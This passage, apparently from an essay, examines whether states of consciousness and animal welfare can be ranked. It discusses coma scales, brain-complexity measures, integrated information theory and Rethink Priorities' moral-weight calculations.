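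Their example uses three coloured chips, one of which is a fixed reference. Suppose the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right chip. If an experimenter swaps the two chips' colours, the left one no longer looks less similar, so the relation and the feeling that goes with it both disappear. If the experimenter instead gives both chips new colours and the left one still looks less similar, both remain. The order "less similar to the reference" therefore belongs to experience, unlike alphabetical order, since nobody experiences chocolate as coming before landscape in the alphabet.

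Numbers meet this test less well than orders do. Kleiner and Ludwig consider measuring the distance between two colours by counting the steps of similarity between them. They doubt that people ever experience two colours as exactly seven steps apart, for example. By the same reasoning, a numerical level of consciousness would not be part of experience even if conscious states had a total ordering, though it could still be a useful description of them.

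The preorder of levels and the ranking of layered combinations have a different problem: they compare whole experiences. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* distinguishes the internal organisation of a single experience from the relations between experiences. Kleiner and Ludwig's conditions apply to aspects that one person has in the same experience. Nobody has a human's experience and an octopus's at once, so an order of species can't meet the conditions.

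Memory might help compare different states of the same person. Someone who has just woken could feel that a remembered dream was more vivid than the bedroom they now see. Both the memory and the sight of the bedroom are aspects of the waking experience, so the relation between them could meet the conditions. But the memory may be more or less vivid than the dream was.

An order can also be real without belonging to experience in this sense. One person's headache can last longer than another's even though neither person experiences the comparison. Supporters of integrated information theory could treat levels similarly. According to *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026), an experience feels the way it does because of its own internal structure, and "not relative to something else". On this view, any order among experiences would have to follow from what each is like in itself. Tsuchiya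 and Saigo, by contrast, hope to characterise experiences by their relations to one another.

The merging in the layered model is more likely than the ranking to meet the conditions. Kleiner and Ludwig argue that when people experience several things as unified, there is a further aspect to what it is like to experience them together. If so, merging the melody and the chocolate corresponds to something in experience. But they also think everything in a single experience is arguably unified. If ⊙ means unity of that kind, anyone who hears the melody, tastes the chocolate and sees the landscape at once is already in G ⊙ H ⊙ K, and the unranked combinations never occur as single moments of experience. To avoid this, the model needs a narrower meaning of "together", such as hearing a bang and seeing a door slam as one event.

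### What data could show

Researchers could test for a partial ordering within a single experience by showing people two pictures side by side and asking which looks more vivid. Participants could also answer "equally vivid" or "neither". The pictures could differ in contrast and sharpness, and the researchers could predict that one will look more vivid if it has at least as much contrast and sharpness as the other and more of at least one.

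They would first need to check that the answers are transitive. Kleiner and Ludwig assume this for similarity of colour but regard it as an empirical question. Tsuchiya and Saigo make a riskier assumption in a second toy model, which covers the contents of consciousness. They assume that if the red of a sunset is nearly indistinguishable from that of a crayon, and the crayon's from that of wine, then the sunset's is nearly indistinguishable from the wine's. But small differences can add up, so the sunset's red could be easy to tell from the wine's. Tsuchiya and Saigo point to another framework that allows degrees of similarity.

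The researchers would then swap or alter the pictures and check whether the relation "more vivid" appears and disappears as predicted. The prediction has to come from something other than the participants' answers. If "more vivid" were defined as whatever people report as more vivid, their reports could never contradict the relation, and the test would show nothing.

For the experiment to show that the ordering is only partial, people would have to keep answering "neither" for some pairs when it is repeated and when one picture is made slightly sharper. If the answers for four pictures followed the pattern of the four profiles used earlier, margins of error on a single scale couldn't explain them. The pictures might still have an order of vividness that people fail to notice, but that wouldn't matter for Kleiner and Ludwig's conditions, because an order that nobody feels is not a structure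 of experience.

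## What single-number measures of consciousness rank

Doctors and researchers assigned numbers to states of consciousness long before anyone had settled whether those states can be ranked. Some numbers come from a patient's behavior in a bedside exam, others from brain recordings, and one, integrated information, from a theory of what consciousness is. Each measure gives an exact ranking of something, such as how many responses a patient shows or how hard a brain signal is to compress. It ranks consciousness only if conscious states have an order of their own and the measure's ranking matches it.

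### The Glasgow Coma Scale

Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett developed the Glasgow Coma Scale in 1974, and hospitals use it mostly for head injuries. An examiner scores eye opening from 1 (none) to 4 (spontaneous), speech from 1 (none) to 5 (orientated), and movement from 1 (none) to 6 (obeys commands), then adds the scores for a total between 3 and 15. Doctors conventionally call an injury severe at 8 or below, moderate from 9 to 12, and mild at 13 or above.

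The scale originally described three responses in words. According to the official website's *Frequently Asked Questions*, numbers were added later to make findings easier to enter in a databank, and clinicians should always describe the three responses instead of giving only the sum.

The Glasgow Coma Scale adds up scores for eye, verbal and motor responses. These scores can form 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 profiles but only 13 totals, and 18 different profiles share a total of 9. If one profile scores at least as high as another on every response and higher on at least one, it has a higher total, but a higher total doesn't guarantee that the profile is at least as high on every response. Only 3,030 of the 7,140 pairs of profiles can be ranked by comparing each response. In the other 4,110 pairs, each profile scores higher than the other on at least one response. The total still ranks 3,377 of those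 pairs and ties the remaining 733.

Patients with the same total on the Glasgow Coma Scale can have very different chances of survival. A total of 4 means that one response scores 2 and the other two score 1. In records of 204,181 injured patients, Healey, Osler and colleagues (2003, *Improving the Glasgow Coma Scale score*) found that 52% of those with a total of 4 survived if the extra point was for movement, 73% if it was for speech and 81% if it was for eye opening.

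Reith, Lingsma and Gabbe (2017), in *Differential effects of the Glasgow Coma Scale Score and its components*, looked for the same effect in 54,069 adults with brain injuries. All 120 possible profiles occurred, although some were presumably data-entry errors, such as the profile of a patient who spoke normally with their eyes shut while their limbs flexed abnormally. Totals of 3 and 15 can each come from only one profile. For every other total except 6 and 7, death rates differed significantly between profiles with that total.

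Even so, adding up the responses loses little information about who will die. Reith and colleagues compared statistical models that used the total with models that used the three responses separately. In the largest of their three datasets, the total explained roughly 20.2% of the variation in deaths and the separate responses 21.1%. The differences were similar in the other two datasets.

A likely reason is that patients are not spread evenly over the 120 profiles. Between 3 and 7, most patients have the lowest scores for eyes and speech, so a higher total usually means better movement. From 7 to 12, movement hardly changes, and the total rises because speech and eye opening improve. If every patient followed the same path, each profile would score at least as high as the one before on all three parts, and the total would rank them all correctly. Real patients seem to stay close enough to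 a single path for the total to work well on large groups.

A ranking by risk of death is not a ranking by consciousness. In *Diagnosing Level of Consciousness* (2021), Bodien, Barra and colleagues diagnosed each of the 120 profiles by its most advanced behaviour. A patient who only opens their eyes counts as vegetative, meaning awake but with no sign of awareness. A patient who reaches towards the source of a pain counts as minimally conscious. Doctors often define coma as a total of 8 or less, but none of the 654 assessments with a total of exactly 8 fitted coma. About 5% fitted the vegetative state and 95% the minimally conscious state.

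The Glasgow Coma Scale total can even rank a vegetative patient above a minimally conscious one. Someone who reaches towards the source of a pain but neither opens their eyes nor makes a sound scores 1 for eyes, 1 for speech and 5 for movement, a total of 7, and counts as minimally conscious. Someone who is silent, with open eyes and limbs that only flex abnormally, scores 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 and counts as vegetative.

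Bodien and colleagues did not intend their rule for diagnosing individuals, because the Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) leaves out important signs, such as whether a patient's eyes follow a moving object. Teasdale and two colleagues replied in a 2022 letter titled "GCS is not directly comparable to disorders of consciousness". Their point is a fair defence of the scale, but it is also a reason not to read the total score as a level of consciousness.

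The three responses might still be rough signs of a single underlying quantity. Mateen, Horton and Playford (2022) tested this in *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores*. They used a Rasch model, which assumes that each patient has one level of consciousness and that the likelihood of a response depends only on that level and the response's difficulty. Records of 48,417 patients with totals from 4 to 14 fitted the model badly. The reliability index was 0.33, and researchers usually want at least 0.7 to tell even two groups apart. Mateen and colleagues concluded that the total can't reliably order patients between the two extremes, and found little support for treating it as an interval scale.

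The poor fit does not prove that the patients cannot be ranked, because inconsistent scoring could also cause it. Different staff made the assessments, and some assessments took place before the patient reached hospital. Either way, trauma researchers are moving towards profiles. *The CBI-M framework for characterization of traumatic brain injury* evaluates a proposal to replace "mild", "moderate" and "severe" with separate findings from clinical examination, blood tests and brain scans, along with other factors that affect recovery.

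### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

Specialists usually diagnose disorders of consciousness with a longer examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. It has six subscales, for hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. Low scores on a subscale indicate reflexes, and high scores indicate behaviour that requires thought. The maximum subscale scores are 4, 5, 6, 3, 2 and 3, so there are 10,080 conceivable profiles of subscale scores but only 24 possible totals, from 0 to 23.

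Three patients in *Differential brain activity in patients with disorders of consciousness* each had a total of 10.

| | Aged 69 | Aged 18 | Aged 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vision | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Movement | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mouth and speech | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Communication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total three months later | 11 | 23 | 14 |

All three patients had a total score of 10, but their abilities differed. The 18-year-old could move on command (a score of 3 for hearing), while the 48-year-old showed no response to anything visual but had the best movement of the three. Three months later, the 18-year-old had reached the maximum score and the 69-year-old had gained one point. The patients also differed in age and in how long they had been ill, so we can't conclude from these cases that their profiles predicted the outcomes.

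The diagnosis depends on which signs a patient shows, not on the total. As *Validity of the Early Functional Ability scale (EFA) among critically ill patients* explains, a patient counts as minimally conscious if they show at least one sign from a list that includes following an object with their eyes, moving on command and saying an intelligible word. Suppose one patient turns towards sounds (2 points), blinks at a sudden threat (1), pulls away from pain (2), makes reflexive mouth movements (1) and has open eyes (2). These add up to 8, and all of them are compatible with the vegetative state. Another patient whose only responses are open eyes (2) that follow a moving mirror (3) scores 5 and is minimally conscious.

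Some researchers nevertheless diagnose by the total because one number is easier to analyse. *Stimulation-related modifications of evolving functional brain networks in unresponsive wakefulness* uses a cut-off of 8 and notes that published cut-offs range from 8 to 10. A patient with a total of 9 could therefore be classed as minimally conscious in one study and vegetative in another.

### Awareness without visible responses

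Both scales can score only a patient's visible behavior. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 2006 study in which Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman five months after a severe head injury. Doctors had diagnosed her as vegetative. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced a different pattern of blood flow in her brain, similar to the patterns in healthy volunteers.

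Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for it in 353 adults at six centres. They gave patients commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded in the recordings. Just under half of these had a bedside diagnosis of coma or the vegetative state. The others had already shown some sign of awareness.

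A positive result is strong evidence because a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep paying attention to imagine a movement for minutes on request. A negative result is much weaker evidence. The researchers also tested 112 patients who visibly followed commands, and only 43 of them (38%) responded in the recordings. Some healthy volunteers fail such tests too. The centres' detection rates ranged from 2% to 45%, partly because they used different tasks and recruited different patients.

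The two kinds of recording also rarely identified the same people. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Awareness may have come and gone between tests, or the tests may require different abilities, so it would be a mistake to rank patients by how many of these tests they pass.

### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index, or PCI, doesn't require the patient to understand or do anything. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that stimulates the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and EEG electrodes record the brain's response. Scott and Carhart-Harris (2019), in *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness*, mention a comparison with hitting a bell and listening to how complex the reverberations are. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response tends to stay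 near the stimulated spot and look much the same at every electrode. In a conscious person, it spreads further and varies more from place to place.

To get a number, researchers turn the response into a grid of ones and zeros that marks where and when activity was significant. They then measure how far the grid can be compressed, using a method related to the one computers use to zip files. One version cuts a sequence, from left to right, into the shortest pieces that have not occurred before. It cuts 0000000000 into four pieces (0, 00, 000 and 0000) and 0100011011 into six (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), so the second sequence is more complex. Finally, researchers adjust the results to make them comparable between recordings.

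Random noise is also hard to compress, so a high number doesn't necessarily come from an organised brain. PCI reduces this problem by counting only activity that the pulse reliably causes.

Silvia Casarotto and colleagues published the main clinical validation of the index in 2016. They started with 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers who had been awake, asleep or anaesthetised. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. This result slightly overstates the index's accuracy, because they chose the threshold to fit these same people. But the conscious conditions included dreaming sleep, so the index was not just detecting responsiveness.

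The researchers then tested 81 patients who could not communicate. PCI was above the threshold in 36 of the 38 minimally conscious patients, so it missed about 5% of them. It was also above the threshold in 9 of the 43 vegetative patients. These 9 could be false alarms, or they could be conscious people whom the bedside examination had missed. Nobody can work out the false alarm rate among vegetative patients without another way to tell which of them are conscious.

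PCI also rises across groups of patients in the order doctors would expect. Scott and Carhart-Harris report that it is lowest in vegetative patients, higher in minimally conscious patients and higher still in those who have recovered beyond that state. People with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but almost completely paralysed, score as high as healthy people. This is good evidence that PCI tracks something other than the ability to move.

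### Signal diversity and psychedelics

Researchers can apply the same kind of compression to ordinary brain activity, without stimulating the brain with a pulse. The result, often called signal diversity, also falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and it is lower in vegetative patients than in minimally conscious ones. But it rose above its normal waking value in Schartner and colleagues' study of psychedelics. Scott and Carhart-Harris add that the increase was larger in people who reported more intense experiences.

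Scott and Carhart-Harris interpret the extra diversity as a sign of richer experience, and they propose testing whether psilocybin could make patients with disorders of consciousness more aware. They note that stimulants such as amphetamine, which mainly increase arousal, are not known to raise diversity. If diversity tracks richness, a psychedelic state could rank above normal waking in that respect.

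More diverse brain activity doesn't necessarily make a state of consciousness higher overall, since diversity can rise while attention gets worse. Scott and Carhart-Harris say that diversity mainly reflects differentiation, or how many different patterns the activity contains. It doesn't directly reflect integration, or how far the parts of the brain work as a whole, which many theories also link to consciousness.

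Evidence from sleep and anaesthesia is also of limited help here. It shows that diversity falls when people lose consciousness, but a measure can be reliable over that range and reflect something else above the normal waking level.

Scott and Carhart-Harris suggest an experiment that could count against their own view. Researchers would give psilocybin to sedated volunteers and record their brain activity and behavior. If the drug made their brain activity more diverse without making them more aware, diversity would not be a reliable guide to awareness.

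### Integrated information

Integrated information theory derives a quantity called Φ (phi) from what its supporters regard as the essential properties of every experience. Φ is supposed to be calculated from the causal connections within a system. PCI was inspired by the theory, but it is calculated from a brain's response to a pulse.

Suppose two switches each copy the other's position at every step. The state of the pair determines its next state, but neither switch's position carries any information about that switch's own next position. If we cut the connections and consider each switch separately, we lose the information about the next state, so the pair is integrated. If each switch kept its own position instead, we would lose nothing by cutting the connections, and the pair would not be integrated.

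The full calculation first finds a group of parts that is more integrated than any overlapping group, and this group is the one that has an experience. It then describes how the group's parts, separately and in combination, constrain each other's past and future states. Finally, it adds up the integrated information in this structure to get Φ.

Φ is a single number, so it ranks all systems, and on the theory's official reading it ranks them by how conscious they are. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* identifies the quantity of an experience with its Φ and its quality with the shape of the structure. If the theory is correct, Φ measures exactly how much consciousness there is at a given moment.

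The best-known difficulty concerns flat grids of logic gates (simple electronic switches) in which each gate is connected to its neighbours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used such grids to argue against the theory in 2014. Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive, so the theory implies that a big enough grid would be more conscious than any human. Páleník writes that Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, accepts that very simple grids can have arbitrarily high Φ and regards this as a counterintuitive prediction.

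In *Integrated information theory* (April 2026), Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues argued that high Φ should not be equated with more consciousness. They are sympathetic to much of the theory, but point out that Φ describes a single moment, whereas a global state such as sleep or wakefulness lasts for some time. They suggest describing a global state with several quantities, such as the average Φ, how much the contents of experience change, and how complex the structure of the experience is. An inactive grid would have a very high average Φ, but the contents of its experience would never change and the structure would be about as simple as possible. It would experience an empty space, without even a sense of time.

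Barrett and colleagues conclude that the grid is only minimally conscious, which goes further than their three quantities allow. The grid is higher than a waking human on average Φ but lower on change and complexity, so neither ranks higher on all three. Ranking the human above the grid requires limiting the weight given to average Φ, and the theory doesn't specify that weight. Comparing all three quantities does remove the conclusion that the grid must be more conscious, which may be all that critics of that conclusion wanted.

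A supporter of the official reading could reply that an empty space is a lot of experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* describes a visual field as a great many spots, large and small, that include and overlap one another. A larger grid has more of these spots, and in that sense more experience. This makes sense of the ranking by Φ, but it also takes the ranking further from what most people mean by "more conscious".

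A more practical problem is that calculating Φ requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. Brains, as researchers usually model them, have memory, meaning that the next state also depends on earlier ones. The theory requires comparing every way of dividing a system into parts and time steps, and Barrett and colleagues argue that the calculation has no definite result if even one of these divisions has memory. So far researchers have computed Φ only for small artificial models. The theory as it stands can't rank the dreamer and the sedated patient, because neither has a well-defined Φ, though their levels of consciousness may still be comparable.

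Barrett and colleagues object to descriptions of PCI as an approximation of Φ, arguing that an approximation must have a known maximum error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's in this sense, because physicists can calculate how far a rocket will stray from the path Newton's theory predicts. PCI is more like gross domestic product, which is informative about a country's standard of living but doesn't approximate it. Other stand-ins for Φ often move in opposite directions when researchers make the same change to a simple model, so they would also rank systems differently. PCI's success is therefore weak support for the ranking Φ would give, and Barrett and colleagues note that this success also fits rival theories.

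### Detecting consciousness and ranking it

A pregnancy test detects a hormone. Enough of the hormone is very good evidence that someone is pregnant, but a person with twice as much is not more pregnant. Similarly, a measure can be excellent at detecting whether someone is conscious without showing how conscious they are.

The evidence for PCI mostly shows that it can detect consciousness. In the validation study, 150 people reported whether they had been conscious, and the PCI threshold matched their reports. They did not rank their experiences, so the study could not show that someone with a score of 0.5 was more conscious than someone with a score of 0.4. Recording brain activity to see whether a patient follows commands without moving also gives a yes-or-no result, and only a positive result is reliable.

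Many decisions only require detecting whether a patient is conscious. Relatives and doctors considering whether to withdraw life support want to know whether the patient may be aware, and so does a nurse deciding whether to explain a procedure before starting it. The older scales perform poorly even at this. Bodien and colleagues' 2021 study cites an estimate that the Glasgow Coma Scale misses consciousness in 38% of conscious patients.

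Some evidence also supports ranking. A patient who begins to follow objects with their eyes, then moves on command and finally holds a conversation, without losing any ability, has moved up by dominance. Average PCI rises across the corresponding diagnoses. But a one-way score would also rise across them, and it would rank even states that have no order.

To check whether a measure ranks a dream and light sedation correctly, researchers would need an independent reason to call one higher. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues argue in *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) that the field has not agreed on what to measure as consciousness or how to measure it. If PCI were 0.45 in the dream and 0.40 under sedation, both values would be well above the threshold, so we could be fairly confident that both people were conscious. The extra 0.05 would show that the dreamer's brain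 gave a more complex response to the pulse.

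## How a moral weight is computed and what ranking it needs

A charity that can help either caged hens or farmed carp has to compare them, even if nobody knows which is more conscious. Moral weights let it do this by giving each species a number relative to a human. The most comprehensive set comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied eleven farmed species in 2021 and 2022.

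The project assumes hedonism, the view that welfare depends only on how good or bad a being feels, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. (The next section covers the alternative to unitarianism, that some beings have a higher moral status.) If both are true, a chicken's moral weight at a given moment depends only on its welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst it can feel. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that a pig's welfare range is the difference between full health in an animal sanctuary and a botched slaughter.

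A welfare range of 0.5 means that an animal's best and worst feelings are about half as intense as a human's. It doesn't mean that two animals are worth one human. If the animal lives for 10 years and a human for 80, the animal can have only a sixteenth as much welfare over its lifetime.

### Following a chicken through the calculation

Nobody can measure how intensely a chicken feels, so the researchers looked for traits that might vary with intensity. They reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability to change behavior when the old behavior no longer brings a reward. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how they turned this evidence into numbers.

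Reviewers first judged how likely it was that chickens have each trait. "Likely yes" means a probability between 75% and 100%, "lean yes" means 50% to 75%, and so on down to "likely no". If the reviewers found no evidence, they marked the trait "unknown", and the calculation treats it as absent. For each trait, a computer then picks a probability from the range and gives a simulated chicken the trait with that probability. It repeats this process 10,000 times.

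Next, the computer adds up each simulated chicken's traits and divides by the human total, which assumes that humans have every trait. Traits that the researchers were confident about count five times as much as the others. Suppose a model used two of the high-confidence traits and eight others. A human would score 18. A simulated chicken with one of the two and five of the others would score 10, so its welfare range would be 10/18, or about 0.56.

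That is the simplest kind of model. Another cubes the totals before dividing, which would reduce this chicken's range to 0.17. A third divides the number of traits related to pleasure and pain by the number of cognitive traits, assuming that animals that think less are less able to soften their feelings. The simple sum and this quotient can rank animals in opposite orders. An animal with eight traits of each kind scores 16 on the sum and 1 on the quotient, while an animal with six pleasure and pain traits and three cognitive traits scores 9 and 2.

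The researchers then adjust for how fast a light has to flicker before it looks steady to the animal. A higher threshold might mean that the animal experiences more in each second, and they give this a 28% chance of mattering. If an animal's threshold were twice a human's, giving that doubling a 28% weight would raise the animal's welfare range by 28%.

The result so far assumes that chickens are sentient, meaning they can feel pleasure and pain. The computer therefore multiplies this result by the probability that they are. Earlier estimates gave a median probability of 0.82, and evidence about chickens' traits raises it to 0.90. The formula for this update uses an exponent of ¼ to limit the effect of the evidence. Duffy calls the exponent somewhat arbitrary and writes that ½ or ⅙ would have been equally justified.

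Finally, the researchers combine eight models with equal weights. For chickens, this gives a median of 0.368, with 90% of the results between 0.086 and 0.892. They then add a ninth model, in which an animal's welfare range is its number of neurons divided by a human's. This model gives chickens 0.0024, and adding it lowers the median to 0.327 and the lower end of the interval to 0.002. About a ninth of the results now come from neuron counts, and these are the lowest ones, so the lower end of the interval reflects only that model.

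### The published estimates

Rethink Priorities published these figures for nine of the species, on a scale where a human is 1. They already include the probability of sentience.

| Species | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
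| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon. They kept the result because the intervals overlap heavily and they knew of no principled way to correct it.

The order can also depend on whether we use the median or the mean. In Duffy's figures, chickens have a higher median than octopuses (0.327 to 0.238), but octopuses have a higher mean (0.349 to 0.326) because some of their simulated values are very high. Carp and shrimp swap places in the same way. A charity that wants to do the most good on average should use the mean, so it may need a different ranking from the one in the table.

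The estimates have also changed. *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), a book about the project edited by its leader, Bob Fischer, gives a mean of 0.40 for chickens and 0.27 for octopuses, so chickens now rank higher by mean too. In a reply under a critical post, *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer wrote that the organisation now endorses only what is in the book.

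Fischer recommends focusing on orders of magnitude instead of precise values. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, the researchers are only 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and of the vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of each other.

### Where the calculation needs a common scale

A chicken's welfare range is the difference between its best and worst feelings, so those feelings must lie on at least an interval scale. There must also be a worst feeling. If some pains can't be ranked against each other, a chicken might have two such pains with nothing worse than either, and its welfare range would then have no definite lower end.

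Dividing a chicken's welfare range by a human's requires measuring both in the same unit. Without one, we could double the numbers for chickens but not for humans, raising a chicken's range from 0.6 to 1.2 against a human's 1, so we couldn't say which range is larger. The two species don't need a shared zero point, because adding a constant to all of a chicken's values leaves the difference between its best and worst feelings unchanged.

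Using the range to compare charities requires a zero point. Health economists measure benefits to people in DALYs, or disability-adjusted life years, and averting one DALY is worth a year of healthy life. Rethink Priorities shows how to convert a benefit to hens into DALYs. Suppose that human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, so that a hen's range is 10% of a human's. If moving from a cage to a cage-free barn takes a hen from −2.5 to −1.25, she gains 1.25 points. A year of full health for a human is worth 50 points, so the benefit to each hen is equivalent to averting 0.025 DALYs a year.

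If a hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1 instead, its range would still be 10% of a human's. But moving the hen from halfway down the negative part to a quarter of the way down would be worth 2.25 points, or 0.045 DALYs. The benefit would be 80% larger, even though the moral weight would be the same.

The models also assume that an animal's traits measure how intensely it can feel. *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* uses a simpler formula, which shows how much can depend on this step. It divides an animal's number of neurons by a human's and raises the result to a power. Chickens have about 0.26% as many neurons as humans, so their welfare range is 0.0026 with an exponent of 1, 0.05 with an exponent of 0.5, and 0.33 with an exponent of 0.188, which is the value fitted to the figures in Fischer's book. Every positive exponent ranks the species in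 the same order. So even if we knew that more neurons always meant a wider welfare range, we would have only an ordinal scale, and a chicken's moral weight could be almost anything between 0 and 1.

It is doubtful that neuron counts even put animals in the right order. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, points out that many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling, and that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Brobin also objects to counting traits. For example, shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. And if the list had 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, cognitively sophisticated animals would probably have many more of the added traits, which would increase their lead.

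*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* applies the method to much simpler organisms. One of the models counts 37 traits related to pleasure and pain. A trait judged "likely no" is still given a 12.5% chance of being present on average, so an organism with just one such trait has a welfare range of at least 0.003 if it is sentient. On the same assumption, this model gives bacteria 0.07, farmed shrimp 0.30 and nematodes (tiny worms) 0.39. Fischer replied that nobody should use the models for organisms that are extremely unlikely to be sentient. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why counting traits should measure intensity in shrimp if it doesn't in nematodes.

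Replying to Brobin, Fischer agreed with all the criticisms and called the models toy models that nobody should trust on their own. Fischer wrote that they make more sense to someone who already thinks that animals probably feel about as intensely as humans do, and that anyone who claims a difference has to justify it. In that case, much of the support for the numbers comes from the starting assumption rather than the trait counts.

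Hedonism makes a shared scale more plausible because it holds that everyone's welfare consists of the same kind of thing, feeling good or bad. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* discusses the opposite view, that welfare consists of different things for different species, such as unimpeded flight for birds. If so, there might be no shared quantity to measure. The post counters that birds benefit from flying because it lets them find food and escape predators, and that fish benefit from moving freely for similar reasons.

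Welfare could also include things other than feelings, such as knowledge or friendship, for every species. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that this would probably change the estimated gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain would still be a large part of welfare. The argument works only if friendship and pleasure can be added together, so it fails if they are incomparable.

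### Comparing pains within one individual

Pains differ in duration and intensity. A pain that is both longer and more intense than another is worse. To compare a mild, long pain with a sharp, short one, we need a rate at which intensity makes up for duration.

Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* compares 18 causes of suffering on shrimp farms by how common each is and by the duration and intensity of the pain, including mental suffering. It rates intensity using the Welfare Footprint Project's categories, which are, from mildest to most severe, annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Duration is measured on a ratio scale, but the category names give only the order of the intensities.

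Suppose a disease causes a shrimp 100 hours of annoying pain and a bad slaughter causes it one minute of excruciating pain. If an hour of excruciating pain is as bad as 1,000 hours of annoying pain, the slaughter is equivalent to about 17 hours of annoying pain, and the disease is worse. If the rate is 10,000 to one, the slaughter is equivalent to about 167 hours and is worse. Estimates of such rates from academic work and surveys of animal advocates differ by orders of magnitude.

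Most people would accept a minute of drilling at the dentist's to avoid a month of toothache, so they can rank some of their own pains. But few could say exactly how many hours of dull ache are as bad as a minute of agony. If every rate from 1,000 to 10,000 minutes of dull ache per minute of agony is equally defensible, then a minute of agony is worse than 10 hours of dull ache and not as bad as 200 hours, but whether it is worse than 100 hours has no definite answer.

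Physical pain and grief are harder to compare because they differ in kind. Suppose someone who broke a leg and lost a friend in the same year can't say which felt worse, and a slightly better painkiller wouldn't have settled it. As with the two careers, the pain and the grief probably didn't feel equally bad, but vagueness or poor memory could still explain why the person can't say which was worse.

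Some theories of what feelings are for give a reason to expect a single scale. One theory that Rethink Priorities mentions is that feelings provide a common currency for making decisions. A hungry animal near a predator has to weigh its hunger against its fear, which would be easier if both were amounts of the same thing. Another theory is that feelings help animals learn what to repeat and what to avoid. That would not require a common scale, since an animal could learn to avoid thorns without comparing their sting to its fear of predators.

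Even the first theory supports a common scale only for feelings that compete to guide the same decisions, which grief and the pain of a broken leg rarely do. An animal's choice between two options also doesn't prove that it found one of them worse, because it has to do something even if neither is worse.

Comparisons between individuals are even harder. *Welfare and moral weights* argues that they can be vague, and become vaguer the more the two beings differ. Two people who have had the same operation can compare their experiences of it, but a person and a shrimp have very different nervous systems and perhaps no kinds of feeling in common.

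### The acuity problem

Many of the traits in the calculation are evidence of complex decision-making or a rich emotional life. These traits may show that an animal can distinguish many levels of pain, an ability called acuity, but they don't directly show how bad its worst pain is. Similarly, a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree from 0 to 10 has more marks than one marked only at 0, 50 and 100, but it covers a smaller range.

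Suppose an insect has only two levels of pain, a mild one for a scratch and a strong one for losing a leg. It would do better if it treated overheating as worse than a scratch but not as bad as losing a leg. Evolution could add a level between the two, which would leave the insect's worst pain unchanged. Or it could add a third, stronger level for losing a leg and use the old strong level for overheating. The insect would make the same choices either way, but its welfare range would grow only in the second case.

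There is some reason to expect acuity and range to be correlated. Needlessly severe pain could distract an animal from other dangers, so evolution might have kept pain mild in animals that need only a few levels. But an animal that is about to die should probably ignore everything else, so pain that is more severe than necessary would do little harm then.

To infer welfare range from acuity, we need to know how the two are related. Suppose that a human can distinguish 100 levels of pain and a fish 10. If range is proportional to the number of levels, the human's range is ten times as wide as the fish's. If it grows with the logarithm of that number, the human's is twice as wide. If the two are unrelated, we can't infer anything about range from the number of levels. This is a problem for anyone who estimates welfare ranges from cognitive complexity, whether they conclude that animals matter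 a lot or a little.

The acuity problem is about missing evidence, so it doesn't show that welfare ranges are incomparable. The fish's worst pain may in fact be less intense than the human's, even if we can't tell from any of the traits on the list.

### Individuals without a single welfare number

*Welfare and moral weights* also models the possibility that the capacities behind welfare come in degrees and that it is vague which of them an individual needs. One standard for having welfare might require only that a being can feel something as unpleasant. A stricter one might also require that it is aware of itself as the one suffering. The model gives each individual a separate welfare value for each standard, with a zero for any standard it doesn't meet.

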